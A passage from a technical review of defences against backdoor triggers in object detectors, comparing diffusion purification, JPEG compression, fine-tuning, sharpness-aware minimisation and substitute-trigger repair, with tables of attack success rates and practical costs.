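| Disappearance, VOC | 69.3 → 18.9 | 57.7 → 17.8 | 49.9 → 24.4 |
| Disappearance, COCO | 81.7 → 28.0 | 76.1 → 21.3 | 86.6 → 38.5 |
| Generation, VOC | 98.4 → 0.0 | 99.6 → 6.7 | 92.7 → 52.7 |
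| Generation, COCO | 95.4 → 0.0 | 97.6 → 12.0 | 92.6 → 51.2 |

The method removes every false object caused by the chessboard trigger, and the mAP after cleaning is within three points of a clean detector's. Misclassification is harder to undo on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv5, where the attack's success rate fell to 2% or less.

The white patch is a serious problem for this defence because it has no fine detail for noise or blur to destroy, and the diffusion model may treat what remains as part of the scene. *ODPure* claims a reduction of over 60% in attack success for this trigger, but its tables show no reduction that large. On Faster R-CNN, the reductions range from 22%, for misclassification on COCO, to 56%, for disappearance on the same dataset. The paper treats the white patch as an adaptive attack by someone who knows the defence, but plain patches are among the most common triggers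 in this literature. Examples include the yellow square in *BadNets* and the blue square in BadDet+. An attacker could therefore defeat much of the method without knowing about it.

Cleaning takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, and the diffusion model accounts for nearly all of that time. A camera filming 30 frames per second would record 450 more frames while one was being cleaned. Leaving out the diffusion model would save this time, but in a test on YOLOv5 with VOC it raised the success rate of the disappearance attack from 20.8% to 88.2%. The paper recommends the method for offline audits and cloud checks, and suggests that faster diffusion models could make real-time use possible.

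JPEG compression alone is a much faster way to disturb a trigger, which it does by discarding fine detail. Dunnett and colleagues tried it at various strengths against BadDet+, though only on FCOS and DINO. No setting reduced the attack much without also harming accuracy on clean images. At the most effective setting against the misclassification attack, a JPEG quality of 25, the false label still appeared on more than 60% of marked objects, and the correct label on fewer than 45%. Nobody seems to have published the same test on Faster R-CNN, but there is little reason to expect a better result, because the trigger, a plain blue square, survives compression well.

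### Fine-tuning from COCO to VOC

Removing the backdoor would make these checks unnecessary. The obvious method is to train the detector further on clean data. When Chan and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned COCO detectors on clean VOC images, the two misclassification attacks faded much more than the others. For Faster R-CNN, the success rates were, in per cent:

| Attack | Before, on COCO images | After, on VOC images |
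|---|---|---|
| Generation | 95.4 | 93.8 |
| Disappearance | 80.0 | 63.0 |
| Regional misclassification | 62.8 | 18.1 |
| Global misclassification | 47.4 | 13.9 |

YOLOv3 showed the same pattern, with 92.1% for generation and 17.6% for regional misclassification after fine-tuning.

Chan and colleagues explain the difference by what each backdoor has to do. For generation, the detector only has to recognise the chessboard, which looks the same in both datasets. For disappearance, the trigger has to cancel the features of a person, and for misclassification it has to override the features of many classes, some of which differ between the datasets. They say the "tv" class in VOC also includes computers and monitors, while COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the detector classified only 5% of marked televisions as people, compared with 38% of marked cars.

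This explanation fits the televisions, but cars look similar in both datasets and most of them kept their label too. Competition between labels probably also matters. Fine-tuning on thousands of clean cars strengthens the link between a car's features and the label "car", and a marked car still has those features. When the chessboard is on an empty road, there is no object under it whose label could compete with the trigger's.

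More of the backdoor also survived than the low success rates suggest. When Chan and colleagues scored the fine-tuned Faster R-CNN against the true annotations, the regional triggers reduced its mAP from 72.5% to 41.8%. The global trigger reduced it from 75.6% to 47.7%, although a chessboard in the corner covers only about 1% of a typical VOC image. The triggers therefore still disrupted many detections without producing a confident "person" detection. In the Swedish traffic sign experiment, the trigger also still caused errors, but no longer the one the attacker chose.

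### Why clean images leave the trigger alone

The simple model of Dunnett and colleagues described earlier, in which a proposal's features have a clean part h and a trigger part t, helps to explain why backdoors survive fine-tuning. Suppose that the head calculates the logit of class c by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results:

z(c) = w(c) · (h + t)

Here w(c) holds the weights for class c. On a clean image, t is zero, and the slope of the loss with respect to w(c) is

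(p(c) − 1) · h for the correct class, and p(c) · h for any other class.

Each training step therefore changes the weights only in the direction of h. If the clean and trigger features are entirely separate, w(c) · t never changes. In the earlier example, the chessboard would shift the logits from "car" to "person" just as much after any amount of fine-tuning on clean images. In a real network, the two kinds of features overlap and the backbone also changes, so the backdoor usually fades somewhat, but the clean data doesn't specifically train the detector to ignore the trigger.

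Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a variant of training that might do better. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss L(w). SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, by minimising

the highest value of L(w + e) over all small changes e.

This can move the weights further from where the attacker left them, even when the loss on clean images is already low.

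Dunnett and colleagues tested both kinds of fine-tuning in their January 2026 paper on BadDet+. They fine-tuned four detectors, including Faster R-CNN, on 50 or 100 clean images of Mapillary traffic signs and repeated each test ten times with different images. Even with 100 images, BadDet+ hid more than 40% of marked signs in most cases. Misclassification also remained a serious threat, except for plain relabelling on FCOS after fine-tuning with SAM.

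Relabelling alone generally survived fine-tuning better than BadDet+ did. This may be because BadDet+ has to keep suppressing the correct label, while relabelling only has to add a false one, and fine-tuning on clean images strengthens the correct label. The tests simulate a customer with very little data, so they do not show what thousands of clean images would achieve, though the VOC experiment suggests that false objects, at least, would remain.

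### Training against substitute triggers

In May 2026, Dunnett and colleagues followed up with a repair method that creates a substitute for the trigger, which clean images lack and the defender does not know. The program picks an object in a clean image and searches for a faint change to the pixels inside the object's box that makes the detector misclassify or miss the object. The search tends to exploit the backdoor because it provides a shortcut to such errors. The program then trains the detector to recognise the altered object correctly.

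The search has to work without knowing whether the backdoor misclassifies objects or hides them. It therefore measures how close each prediction is to either outcome and gives more weight to the closer one. The repair adds two terms to the detector's usual loss for each prediction that matches the altered object:

softplus(τ − s(correct)) + softplus(s(wrong) − τ)

Here softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which increases with x, and τ is the detector's confidence threshold. The first term falls as the correct class's score rises. The second falls as the highest wrong-class score drops, so the detector can't keep the loss low by reporting both labels. Applying these terms only to the altered object also keeps the many background predictions from diluting them. Attackers face the same dilution when they try to make objects disappear.

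Dunnett and colleagues tested the method with 500 clean VOC images or 100 clean Mapillary images, about 5% of each training set. They compared it with plain fine-tuning, SAM and pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. The median results over all detectors and attacks were, in per cent:

| | VOC, ASR | VOC, TDR | Mapillary, ASR | Mapillary, TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the older methods | 94.5 | 15.6 | 65.3 | 42.7 |
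| New method | 16.3 | 67.6 | 3.7 | 86.1 |

The improvement is large, but the detector loses up to a tenth of its original mAP. With a quarter of the clean images, the median ASR was still 26.9% on VOC and 10.8% on Mapillary.

These medians combine two kinds of attack, and the method works much better against misclassification than against disappearance. After the repair, misclassification succeeded on 12.6% of marked objects in VOC and 1.4% in Mapillary, but disappearance still succeeded on 37.9% and 25.1%. The method does not address generation, which survived fine-tuning best in Chan's experiment.

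The tests covered FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO but not Faster R-CNN. The two added terms could be applied to the proposals in Faster R-CNN's detection head with little change. A backdoor in the RPN would be harder to remove, because the head cannot correct the result for a marked object that gets no proposal. The usual loss on the altered image does train the RPN, but it is not known whether that would be enough. The existing repair for two-stage detectors resets the suspect module, but no one has reliably measured how well that works either.

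### What each defence asks of the user

| Defence | Clean data | Access to weights | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector Cleanse | 100 crops of objects | no, but needs all class probabilities | 100 blends per detected box |
| TRACE | 30 backgrounds, a stop sign and a reference picture per class, all from public sources | no | about 80 detector runs per image |
| *ODPure* | none | no | about 15 seconds per image |
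| JPEG compression | none | no | very little per image |
| Fine-tuning, with or without SAM | 50 to 100 annotated images in the 2026 tests | yes | one round of training |
| Substitute triggers | 100 to 500 annotated images in the main tests | yes | one longer round of training |

A customer who rents a detector as an online service can use only the run-time methods. Even Detector Cleanse may be unusable, because many services return just one label and score for each box. A customer who has the weights can combine methods, for example by training against substitute triggers first and checking images later.

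The slow checks are most useful where a detection leads to a decision that can wait. At the depot gate described earlier, the program could run TRACE or *ODPure* only when the detector reports a tractor, and a driver can wait 15 seconds. But if the blue square on the van works like the plain patches in the tests, *ODPure* might well leave the false label in place.

An intruder alarm has no such moment, because the detector reports nothing when a disappearance attack succeeds. No event indicates which frame to check, so the operator would have to test every frame or a regular sample. At 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, *ODPure* could check four frames a minute, and an intruder who crosses the camera's view in ten seconds might not appear in any of them.
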